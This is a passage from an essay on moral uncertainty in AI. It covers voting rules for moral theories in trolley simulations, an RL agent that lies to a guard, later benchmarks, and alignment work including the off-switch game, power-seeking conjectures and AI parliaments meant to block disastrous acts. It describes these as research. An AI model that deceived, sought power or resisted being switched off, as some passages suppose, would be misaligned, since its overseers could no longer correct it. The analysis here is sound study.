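Suppose there are four people on the track and the agent gives equal weight to the two theories' unadjusted scores. Q-learning estimates the utilitarian value of lying as if the push will follow, so lying looks 3 points better than not lying. The deontological penalty for lying is only 0.5, so the agent lies. At the next step, pushing is still 3 points better under utilitarianism but 4 points worse under deontology, so the agent does not push. It has lied and saved nobody, which is no better than doing nothing by the utilitarian scores and worse by the deontological ones. Agents trained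 with Q-learning often did this. With the SARSA target, the utilitarian estimate comes to reflect that the push will not happen, so lying has no utilitarian advantage and the deontological penalty is enough to stop the agent lying.

If the σᵢ stay constant, Variance-SARSA is equivalent to training on a single reward in which theory i has weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. Variance voting is therefore the credence-weighted sum with a particular rule for setting the exchange rate between theories. The equivalence also means that learning converges if the σᵢ do. They did in the experiments, but this isn't guaranteed, since the σᵢ and the policy depend on each other. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which the process can never converge, and they suggest a variant that they expect, but have not proved, would always converge.

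### Arrow's conditions

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can have every property one would want. Ecoffet and Lehman restate three of his conditions for moral theories:

- **Non-dictatorship:** the outcome does not simply follow one predetermined theory.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if every theory prefers A to B, the agent does not choose B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if the agent chooses A over B, adding a third option does not make it choose B.

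Arrow's theorem implies that a deterministic voting system that satisfies the second and third conditions must violate the first. Lotteries might avoid this result, but Ecoffet and Lehman found that they had other serious problems.

They prove that variance voting is Pareto efficient once learning has converged. Suppose A has at least as high a value as B under every theory, and a higher one under some theory in which the agent has credence. Subtracting the same average from both values, dividing by σᵢ and weighting by credence preserves each theory's order, so A has the higher total and the agent will not choose B. Because variance voting is Pareto efficient and not a dictatorship, it must sometimes violate independence, and they give an example.

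They conjecture that Nash voting has the opposite strengths, satisfying independence but not Pareto efficiency, though they say they have no formal proof. Their reasons are that equilibria can be bad for everyone and that adding an option left Nash voting unaffected in an experiment. A single experiment is weak support for a claim about all possible sets of options.

### Trolleys on a grid

The agents could move up, down, left or right on a small grid. The trolley advanced one square to the right at each step. If the agent was standing on the switch when the trolley reached the fork, the trolley took the side track. Ecoffet and Lehman varied the credences during training, along with X, which ranged between 1 and 10, so a designer could later change the credences without retraining the agent. They trained each system for 10 million steps and then plotted what it did at every combination of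 credence and X.

In the classic problem, Nash voting was completely insensitive to the stakes. The agent followed the theory with the higher credence whether there were two people on the track or ten, because neither voting agent had any reason to save its budget when there was nothing else to vote on. With fixed credences, this comes close to the dictatorship that Arrow's first condition excludes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten, its first decision became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, because the voting agents held back part of their budgets when few lives were at risk.

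Variance voting took account of the stakes even in a single decision. In a simplified example, the agent makes one decision, the two theories have equal credence, and there are between 1 and 10 people on the track, with each number equally likely. The utilitarian variance for a given X is ((X − 1)/2)², which averages 7.125, so σ is about 2.67. For deontology, σ is 0.5. The utilitarian votes favour switching by (X − 1)/2.67, and the deontological votes oppose it by 1/0.5 = 2. Switching wins when X − 1 is more than 5.34, so the agent switches when there are 7 or more people. The thresholds in the real grid differ because the agent makes several moves before the trolley arrives.

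The double trolley problem adds a large man whom the agent could push onto the track, and puts two people on the side track instead of one.

| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is neither theory's first choice when X is more than 1, but it is a sensible compromise if many people are on the main track. Apart from small artefacts, the Nash voting agents never chose it. They pushed the man when utilitarianism had more credence and did nothing when deontology had more. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that this was because the agents were trained against a known opposing theory. To test this, they sometimes trained the agents against an artificial theory that scored pushing at −1 and switching at −4. Agents trained without information about which theory they faced did occasionally compromise.

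The agents trained with variance voting flipped the switch whenever the credences were fairly close, and did so more readily as X rose. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, an agent with equal credences would do nothing for up to 3 people and flip the switch for 4 or more. It would push the man only if its credence in utilitarianism were above about 81 per cent. Many people expect this behaviour of a person who takes both theories seriously.

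Some of the evidence on Nash voting is less firm than this account suggests. Training was often unstable, and in those cases the published plots are the ones Ecoffet and Lehman judged to show the equilibrium best. They also tried deducting the square of each vote from the voting budget, a method economists usually prefer. Some compromises then appeared in the double trolley problem, but the agent also sometimes lied to the guard without pushing the man. Ecoffet and Lehman attributed the compromises to unstable training.

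### A doomsday option that nobody wants

In the last problem, the agent can flip the switch, do nothing, or set off a disaster that harms a great many people.

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is by far the worst option under both theories, and no agent ever chose it. But including it made the variance-voting agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have flipped the switch.

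In the simplified illustration, adding the doomsday option raises σ 52-fold for utilitarianism, from 2.67 to about 139.9, but only 9-fold for deontology, from 0.5 to about 4.50. The utilitarian margin for switching is now only (X − 1)/139.9, while the deontological margin against it is 1/4.50, or about 0.22. Switching wins only if X − 1 is more than about 31.1, so the threshold rises from 7 people to about 33. Since there are never more than 10 people on the track, an agent with equal credences never switches. With exactly 10 people there, an agent would need more than 37 per cent credence in utilitarianism to switch without the doomsday option, and more than 78 per cent with it.

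A designer could delete any option that every theory rates below some other option before calculating the variances, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do with the proposal to inject rats. That works here, but if the designer adds a third theory that has a tiny credence and favors doomsday, the option has to be restored and the distortion returns. The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting, because a voting agent doesn't need to use any of its voting budget to oppose an option that has no support.

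### What the numbers leave out

"Utilitarianism" in these experiments is minus the number of people harmed. This omits a lot, including how badly each person is hurt, but a utilitarian would recognise the idea. "Deontology" is less like the theory it is named after. In the guard problem, pushing a man to his death is exactly as bad as telling eight lies, and in the last problem, doomsday is as bad as flipping the switch ten times. Ecoffet and Lehman chose these figures by hand so that the options would be ranked in a plausible order.

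The structure is also wrong for many deontologists. The agent adds up each theory's scores over an episode, so the voting agent for deontology would accept one lie now to avoid two later, which a strict deontologist would refuse to do. Ecoffet and Lehman also consider only theories whose rankings satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which probably excludes Kant's.

They acknowledge most of this. They say that their examples need only the high-level distinction between the two families of theories, and they call the design of ethical reward functions for realistic settings "another substantial challenge". An agent in the real world would first have to recognise bodily harm, distress or a broken promise. They also mention a different line of research, in which researchers would ask experts for scores on a common scale, or for the right action in various cases, so that the simple weighted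 sum could still be used.

So the experiments test voting rules, and we learn little from them about moral theories. Every result would still hold if the rows were relabelled "speed" and "comfort" for a driverless taxi. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that their methods could balance rewards that have nothing to do with ethics. The results are still useful, because anyone who wants to hedge between theories needs a rule that works, and it helps to know how the available rules fail. But the experiments include very little about Kantian ethics, so a reader will not learn much from them about how a Kantian and a utilitarian might share control of a machine.

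### From single choices to sequences

The paper's clearest contribution to philosophy is to treat the agent's options as single actions. Philosophers of moral uncertainty usually describe options as if they were whole possible worlds, but an agent on a grid chooses only its next move, and people mostly choose this way too. Earlier writers had let theories bargain over several decisions together, but they treated the decisions as a fixed list, whereas each act of a learning agent also changes which choices come later.

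The example of lying to the guard also applies to people. Someone who is unsure between two theories should judge a first step by what she is likely to do after it while still undecided, not by what someone fully committed to one theory would do. If she knows she will never bring herself to push the man, she has no utilitarian reason to lie to the guard.

Sequences of votes also create new opportunities for manipulation. Under Nash voting, a voting agent might steer towards situations where a rival theory has a great deal at stake, so that the rival uses up its budget and loses later votes. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but did not test it. It resembles the threats that worried Yudkowsky about the moral parliament, although this strategy works without any threat being made.

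Variance voting has a less obvious drawback, caused by the same averaging that makes it sensitive to stakes. Suppose that in the simplified illustration, without doomsday, anything from 1 to 100 people might be on the track. The utilitarian σ rises to about 28.7, and an agent with equal credences now switches only for 59 people or more. It would let ten people die, although the version trained on smaller numbers would have saved them and the scores for that choice are the same in both cases. By the same reasoning, a paramedic who often has lives at stake would give less weight to saving an additional life than a librarian with identical credences would. One might defend this as a way of giving each theory a fair share of influence over a lifetime, but that is an odd reason to let the ten people die.

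### Successors, 2023 to 2026

Later researchers have mostly addressed the paper's simplifications one at a time. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) re-examined how the weighted sum behaves when the scores really are on one scale. Their example is a firefighting robot with time to deal with only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are home.

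| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right because of a theory with 1 per cent credence. Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition of fanaticism and prove that MEC is fanatical to the highest degree. They propose two alternatives, a trimmed average that leaves out extreme scores and the weighted median. They prove that the weighted median is not fanatical at all, and under it the robot goes left.

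The median achieves this by giving up most of the benefit of hedging. Whenever one theory has more than half the credence, the median score of every option is that theory's score, so the robot follows that theory alone. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, would never split the drug if she thought one view of chimpanzees even slightly more likely than the other.

Ecoffet and Lehman kept the credences fixed across situations. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the circumstances and even with the action. In their version of the story, the left-hand room holds insulin for a country under blockade. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict whether the blockade will last, so the designer multiplies the weight of utilitarianism by 0.1 for that room only. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods,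 including MEC, then violates a weak form of Pareto efficiency.

To illustrate how this could happen, suppose the credences start out equal, utilitarianism scores the left room at 10 and the right at 9, and deontology scores them at 1 and 0. Both theories favour the left room. Cutting utilitarianism's weight for that room and rescaling lowers its credence there to 1/11, so the left room averages about 1.8 and the right room 4.5. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears when the groups are combined, and they blame methods that ignore context. A simpler diagnosis is that doubt about the blockade is doubt about a fact, which a utilitarian can already handle by giving the insulin a less extreme expected score. Lowering her credence in utilitarianism because a robot is bad at forecasting confuses whether a theory is true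 with whether a machine can apply it.

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) replace the hand-set numbers with ones from a language model. They first train an agent on an ordinary task, such as finding milk in a room full of crying babies. Then they describe each situation to the language model and prompt it to reason from each of five "moral clusters": consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each cluster, the model outputs probabilities for the possible actions that add up to 1. A formula for combining conflicting evidence merges the five sets of probabilities into an extra reward, while a penalty limits how far the agent moves from its original policy. They report that this method is more consistent and depends less on hand-written ethical rewards than other ways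 of combining the probabilities.

This removes the problem of units, since every cluster outputs probabilities. But a probability of 0.9 measures only the model's confidence that an action is best by deontological standards, not how wrong the alternatives are. An obvious mild preference and an obvious grave prohibition would both get probabilities near 1. The hand-set tables were at least an attempt to represent that difference in severity.

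*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) also combines language models with moral theories, but it still uses MEC to combine models based on different theories. The planning framework in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses a priority ranking of theories instead of credences. Those affected by a decision set the ranking, which can include ties, and the planner judges each choice by how defensible it would look in hindsight.

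Rosen, Singh and their co-workers rank individual norms instead of theories. Their benchmark, *MoralityGym* (2026), has 98 trolley-style environments and is the largest test of this kind discussed here. In one, the agent can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one bystander in front of it. If "do no personal harm" outranks "minimise harm", the first norm has a weight of 200 and the second a weight of 1. Doing nothing then scores 0.995 out of 1, diverting the trolley 0.997 and pushing the bystander 0.004. Reversing the ranking changes the scores to 0.005, 0.403 and 0.796. The weights preserve the priority of the higher norm, which Ecoffet and Lehman's scores could not. But under the first ranking, saving two lives adds only 0.002 to the score, and the designer has to be certain which ranking is right. Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for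 training agents under safety constraints showed important limitations on the benchmark.

Other researchers have looked for moral uncertainty in language models. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models were highly uncertain which action to prefer in ambiguous moral scenarios. A group of mostly larger models had clear preferences even in these scenarios, choosing one action over the other about 80 per cent of the time on average. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, in *Dropouts in Confidence*, treated such confidence as a fault. When they made models less certain in moral dilemmas, the models' decisions moved closer to people's.

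Neither finding shows uncertainty between moral theories. A model's uncertainty between two actions may reflect uncertainty between Kant's and Mill's theories, or it may result from misinterpreting the instructions, which was one explanation for the uncertainty in the 2023 tests. *MoralReason* (2025) deals more directly with moral theories, but not with uncertainty between them. It trains a model to apply one named framework consistently to new cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios with reasoning written out from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical points of view.

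Models of that kind could serve as delegates in a moral parliament. *Automated Parliaments* proposes one in which AI models represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, suggest motions and vote on them. Such a delegate might judge a proposal that its designer had never scored, such as dangling George's legs over the track. Someone would still have to check that the deontological delegate objects for a deontologist's reasons, and its voting record would not be enough to confirm this.

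## How far alignment research took up moral uncertainty before 2022

Alignment researchers were discussing parliaments of simulated delegates years before language models could act as the delegates. The idea came up in work on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes CEV roughly as doing what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings.

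### A parliament of possible selves

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, described a version of CEV for one person. A computer would simulate many versions of that person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of them would then vote and make trades in a parliament.

Muehlhauser and Williamson were responding to the philosopher David Sobel's objections to ideal advisor theories, on which what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would advise. Sobel doubted that such an adviser could compare two lives without having led both, or remember one life properly while leading the next. The adviser might also conclude that her ordinary self was so limited that it would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson argued briefly that a parliament could overcome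 some of these objections. It plausibly helps with memory, since no delegate has to have led every life. But the delegates must then compare lives by voting, and one reader asked why that should be acceptable. Nobody regards voting as the final answer to comparing the well-being of different people, so it is unclear why it should be the final answer for different versions of one person.

Another comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered for combining these voices. He explained that AI designers need a procedure that a computer could at least approximate. Telling a chess programmer that the program should make "good moves" doesn't help her. She can make progress once a good move is defined as one that leads to a winning position, even if no computer can search every line of play. He liked the parliament more because it sounded like such a procedure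 than because it was plausible as an ultimate account of ethics.

This is close to the preference for "computationally friendly concepts" that Wallach and Vallor criticised. The charge of ignorance fits much less well, because the same comment draws on John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree, and on William Frankena's list of things valuable in themselves. In an earlier paper, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm had also used thought experiments from moral philosophy and recommended theories based on people's ideal preferences.

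But in Muehlhauser and Williamson's version of the parliament, the delegates represent a person's possible selves instead of moral theories. A Kantian is included only if the person might have become one. The uncertainty is about what the person would want, and she could resolve all of it and still be wrong about morality.

Bostrom's own book on AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), is closer to the philosophers' question. He used the term "indirect normativity" for strategies in which designers specify a machine's values by describing how to find them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) cites the book when it discusses values specified this way. Designers might tell a machine to follow whatever values the true moral theory endorses, or whatever values an exemplar of virtue would promote. This is a response to moral uncertainty, because designers who already knew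 the true theory could specify its values directly. It differs from hedging because the machine is supposed to find the answer. MEC or a parliament would still be useful for deciding what the machine should do until then.

### Uncertainty about a reward function

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and their colleagues studied machines that are uncertain about what a person values, which is easy to confuse with moral uncertainty. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which they introduced in 2016, the machine learns about those values by interacting with the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines whether such a machine would let a person switch it off.

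Here is an illustration of the reasoning. A robot is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the plan and let the user decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot should ask, because the user will stop it exactly when the plan is bad. This gives a machine a reason to accept correction without a separate rule requiring obedience.

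The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer and that both possible values are on one scale. The plan might instead be worth 10 if utilitarianism is true and −10 if Kant is right, with the user as unsure as the robot. If she approves the plan with the same probability q whichever theory is true, asking is worth q × 2, which is never more than the value of acting at once. She may still have good reasons to want to be asked, but the robot cannot learn which moral theory is true from someone who does not know. Using the figures 10 and −10 also assumes that utilitarian and Kantian stakes can be compared, and often they cannot.

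Ecoffet and Lehman recognise that uncertainty about rewards is similar to uncertainty about moral theories. In both cases, one of the candidates may be true. They say that their own work concerns theories whose rewards have no common scale. When the rewards do share a scale, averaging over the possible rewards uses the same arithmetic as maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Alignment researchers were therefore already using much of the mathematics of moral uncertainty, but they applied it to hypotheses about what a person wants.

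### Bogosian's uncertain machines

Bogosian argued in 2017 that projects to build moral machines had failed to deal with disagreement among moral philosophers, and that designers should therefore make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. He adopted MacAskill's voting method, described a computational framework for it, and defended it against several objections.

Ecoffet and Lehman call Bogosian's article the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI. But Muehlhauser and Williamson had published a discussion of Bostrom's parliament as part of an AI's goal system four years earlier, so Bogosian's was not the first if that counts. Bogosian himself cites a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman, Nick Tarleton and Henrik Jonsson on machine ethics and moral divergence, and later writers also credit Miles Brundage with proposing in 2014 to make machines morally uncertain. Bogosian has a better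 claim to the first full article on using the philosophers' voting theory in a machine.

Bogosian's article appeared in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. The issue's editors, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, raise a version of the charge of formalism in their introduction, *Minds and Machines Special Edition*. They object that Bogosian's approach seems to assume that one moral theory is correct and that each existing theory has some probability of being it. They think this assumption is modelled on one particular account of scientific truth, and they expect many moral theorists to contest it. They also suggest that MacAskill's mathematical style suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and are readier to compromise than absolutists.

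They raise a further difficulty about where the credences come from. People who disagree about moral theories will also disagree about how much credence each deserves, and then about how to settle that. Bogosian accepts that there will be some errors but says there is no alternative. Boddington and colleagues answer that one can always keep a human in the loop. This is sensible where mistakes are serious and there is time to ask, but the human will need a way to handle her own moral uncertainty. The better reason for involving her is political because, as the editors point out, choosing a procedure for weighing rival theories may be less about finding the best moral answer than about adjudicating between the people who hold those theories.

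### Impossibility theorems as a source of uncertainty

Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, came to the subject from a different starting point. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, began with proofs that some widely shared moral intuitions contradict one another. They come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions:

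- **Quality:** some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making the existing people better off and adding others with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any well-off group, there is some larger, badly off group such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at any chosen level in between.
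- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

The following illustrative numbers are based on the assumptions that a million badly off people are enough for the third condition and that a life at welfare 3 is barely worth living.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| W | 100 people with a welfare of 100 |
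| X | 100 people at 101 and a million at 1 |
| Y | 1,000,100 people at 2 |
| Z | 1,000,100 people at 3 |

By dominance addition, X is at least as good as W. By inequality aversion, Y is at least as good as X, and by egalitarian dominance Z is better than Y. So Z is better than W. But by quality, W is at least as good as Z. No consistent ranking of populations can satisfy all four conditions.

A utility function ranks every outcome, so a machine that maximises one must violate at least one of people's conflicting moral intuitions. Eckersley thinks this already matters for systems that help to allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests, since these trade off the length and quality of different people's lives. Learning the function from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions, which will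 show up in their choices.

He recommends making the objective itself uncertain, and proves two results about how much uncertainty is needed. In the first version, the machine can judge that two outcomes cannot be compared. It must then leave at least two of the comparisons in the cycle open. If it left open only the comparison between W and Z, the other three would settle it by implying that Z is better.

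In the second version, the machine gives a probability to each comparison. Whatever the true ranking is, it violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or higher. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must be 1/n or higher.

Someone with no moral uncertainty can satisfy this bound. A total utilitarian who is certain that the quality intuition is false, for example, gives it a 100 per cent chance of being violated and the other three no chance. The theorem shows what follows from keeping all four intuitions in play, but not that anyone should do so. To rule out the utilitarian's position, Eckersley therefore relies on a separate argument that it would be irresponsible to build one contested answer into a machine while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement.

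Eckersley also rejects the usual ways of combining theories. A fixed exchange rate between total and average well-being might seem reasonable for the present population, but the average would stop mattering if technology allowed a much larger population. He claims that moral parliaments and other weightings have a version of the same problem and do not escape the impossibility results. He is right about the impossibility results, but he overstates the exchange-rate problem for the moral parliament, which needs no common unit.

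Eckersley's own suggestions for acting under uncertainty have familiar weaknesses. One suggestion is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. When the lead is large enough, this rule is much the same as My Favourite Option, and Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, would again not split the drug. Eckersley notes that future work could measure how seriously an act violates a principle, but this would bring back the question of how to compare violations.

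The paper ends with two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley points to human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

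There are two reasons to doubt the second conjecture. First, an agent that averages over its uncertain objectives is still maximising a single function, so the uncertainty makes no difference unless the decision rule also changes. Second, the usual worry about power is that it helps with almost any objective. An agent that does not know which objective is correct could still seek money, computers and freedom from interference, and people able to switch it off may well threaten many of its possible objectives at once. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer when others know something it needs to learn, as in the off-switch example, but that is not enough to make it tolerate other agents in general.

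Eckersley's acknowledgements are evidence of contact between the two fields. He thanks Toby Ord for many conversations and a detailed framing of the problem, and Amanda Askell, who presented an early version at a machine learning conference in 2017. He also thanks several alignment researchers, including Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong, for their help. Ecoffet and Lehman thank Ord for comments on their own work. Roman Yampolskiy's later survey of AI safety, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), discusses Eckersley's paper in a subsection on public choice theory, mostly by quoting impossibility results.

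### Credences estimated from choices

Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus wanted credences that a designer could estimate from data. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), they adapted the philosophers' framework to a latent class choice model, a statistical tool that sorts people into a few groups by their choices. Each group has its own moral preferences, and together the groups represent an AI system's moral uncertainty. According to a summary from TU Delft, they illustrated the approach with an imagined AI in charge of transport policy, asking whether a morally uncertain system would decide differently from a morally certain one.

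It is easy to see how it could. Suppose the choice data contain two groups, and the designer uses each group's share of the population as a credence:

| | Share | Faster road | Safer road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 5 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 3 | 5.6 |

These numbers are invented. A system that followed the larger group would build the faster road, while one that averaged over both groups would build the safer road.

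The model makes credences measurable by redefining them as the share of people in each group, but a group's moral view is not 40 per cent likely to be true just because 40 per cent of people belong to the group. Kim and colleagues made much the same objection to the Moral Machine. A government might still want to use such a model, because it has reason to consider what its citizens think even when they are wrong. But that is an argument about legitimate policy, and the groups in the data need not correspond to any moral theory. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* also considers machines in societies whose members hold different values, and examines the Borda rule as a way to choose between those values.

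### Was normative theory postponed on purpose?

By the end of 2021, this literature included a proposal without algorithms, two theorems, a statistical model and some trolley problems simulated on a grid. Ecoffet and Lehman related their work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, through the problem of avoiding negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase. They suggested that balancing several ethical theories could be another way to limit the harm a machine does while pursuing its task.

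More research went into technical methods than into the normative problem. As late as 2024, Dale and Saad contrasted a "burgeoning research program" on the technical problem with the "relatively little attention" given to the normative one. They say that technical proposals often presuppose that machines should be aligned with human preferences. They think this is far from obvious, given that sadists exist and given humanity's moral record, and refer readers to a footnote in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda, among other sources.

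Preferences were attractive because researchers had good methods for measuring and learning them, whereas many moral concepts are hard to measure. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated agent to do a backflip by having a person judge, about a thousand times, which of two attempts looked more like one. Most people can recognise a backflip without being able to perform one or write down a formula for it, and they don't need a moral theory to do so. Dale and Saad grant that preferences are more tractable, but add that this does not make the approach correct.

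The best defence of alignment researchers is that they put the problems in a sensible order. Arbital presents CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence if its builders trust their ability to align it perfectly. Builders without that ability could know which moral theory was true and still be unable to make a machine follow it. They might do better to learn first how to make a machine carry out a modest instruction and accept correction. A researcher who reasons this way has noticed the normative problem and postponed it, so the charge of ignorance does not apply to her. It may still apply to colleagues who adopted preferences as the target without asking why.

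How long a designer can put off moral questions depends on the system. Dale and Saad see little wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences if it can significantly affect only the owner, but they think a system able to shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's whims. Eckersley sees less room for delay, because decision-support tools already make small choices about people's lives, and the staff who use them are often reluctant to question the output. He also points out that the supposedly modest aim of following people's preferences may itself carry moral commitments. A method that pools the preferences of existing people may give no independent weight to those who do not yet exist, which is a contested position in population ethics.

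Dale and Saad's main argument raises another problem for postponement. They discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so those values are unjustified. They compare this to learning that someone had slipped you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would have lost your reason for holding it. A capable AI might encounter such an argument after its release and change its values. Removing the premises from its training data probably would not prevent this, since the AI could find them elsewhere or infer from the gap that someone had hidden them.

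If that is right, engineers cannot leave moral philosophy until the technical work is finished, because they have to decide how a machine should respond to moral arguments before they release it. But for several training methods, Dale and Saad suggest having the machine seek human approval before high-stakes actions, or otherwise keeping it open to correction, which is very close to what researchers who put control first were trying to achieve. Dale and Saad's argument is a good reason to work on control and moral philosophy at the same time, but a weaker reason to think that the field started in the wrong place.

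### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad propose their own parliament as a safeguard. They cite a similar 2022 suggestion by Dan Hendrycks, lead author on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), and Mantas Mazeika. In Dale and Saad's version, several AI systems with different outlooks vote on what to do. Only the parliament as a whole can act, and only when agreement is high, perhaps unanimous. An argument that misleads one member may not persuade another, in which case the parliament does nothing and people have time to correct the mistake.

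One proposed test uses a parliament of three copies of GPT-4, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The designers would show them invented evidence that evolution led us to believe early death is bad, and that this origin is unconnected to any moral fact. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

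This parliament differs from Newberry and Ord's, which Dale and Saad cite. In Newberry and Ord's version, seats depend on credence and the delegates look for a compromise. Dale and Saad's unanimity rule gives every member a veto, however little credence anyone has in its outlook, so their parliament is designed mainly to prevent disastrous acts. They accept that it suits only situations where doing nothing for a while is safe, which excludes combat and driving on a motorway. Susan could not use it either, because both her patients would die while the members disagreed.

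The protection also depends on the members making different mistakes. If each of three members independently had a 10 per cent chance of being misled, all three would be misled in only one case in a thousand. Three copies of one model share almost all their training, so the real figure could be much closer to one in ten. To reduce groupthink and collusion, Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' architecture and training data as well as their instructions, and perhaps keeping them from debating. They think experiments should settle how well such a parliament would work beyond debunking arguments.

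## Whether moral uncertainty should change what one does

Every method for hedging between moral theories assumes that a person's credences in those theories affect what she should do. Several philosophers deny this. They hold that someone unsure whether utilitarianism is true should still act as the true theory requires, and that her doubts make little or no difference. If they are right, neither MEC nor a moral parliament determines what anyone ought to do, so it hardly matters which is better.

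### Three senses of "ought"

MacAskill and colleagues begin their case for hedging by arguing that people should be morally uncertain. Their reasons are that ethics is difficult, that thoughtful people disagree about it, and that people are overconfident about most things. In psychological studies, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

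They then argue that this uncertainty should affect what people do. In one example, Jane is choosing between foie gras and vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably does not matter morally, but finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither, so it seems Jane should not order the foie gras, even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

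Suppose Susan, the doctor who had to divide a drug between a human and a chimpanzee, also has a patient called Greg, who is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug would cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another would do the reverse. A third would almost completely cure him in either case. Susan should give him the third drug, although she knows it is not the best one for him. Her choice about how to divide the drug between the human and the chimpanzee has the same structure. If doubts about a diagnosis can change what she should do, it seems that doubts about the moral status of chimpanzees can too.

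Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* distinguishes three senses of "ought." What Susan objectively ought to do depends on how the world is, so she ought to give Greg the drug that will in fact cure him completely. What she subjectively ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts, so she ought to give him the safe drug. What she "super-subjectively" ought to do would depend on her moral uncertainty as well. Only in this third sense could it be true that she ought to split the vial between the human and the chimpanzee, which is slightly wrong according to both of her moral theories. Critics of hedging doubt that this third "ought" exists, or that it matters if it does.

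### Blame and false moral beliefs

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, bases her objection on blame. A woman gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. She is not to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she subjectively ought to have done. Harman's argument against hedging then runs as follows:

1. If people subjectively ought to act on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to do what that view requires.
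2. A person is blameworthy only for doing what she subjectively ought not to do.
3. So if people ought to act on their moral credences, anyone who does wrong out of certainty in a false moral view is blameless.
4. But some of these people are blameworthy.
5. Therefore, it is not true that people ought to act on their moral credences.

Harman's evidence for the fourth step includes the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at risk. He has thought about morality as much as most people do and has listened to opposing arguments, but he believes his critics have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. She thinks Max is plainly to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people. The woman with the poison is excused because she did not know the relevant facts, so her case gives no reason to excuse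 Max.

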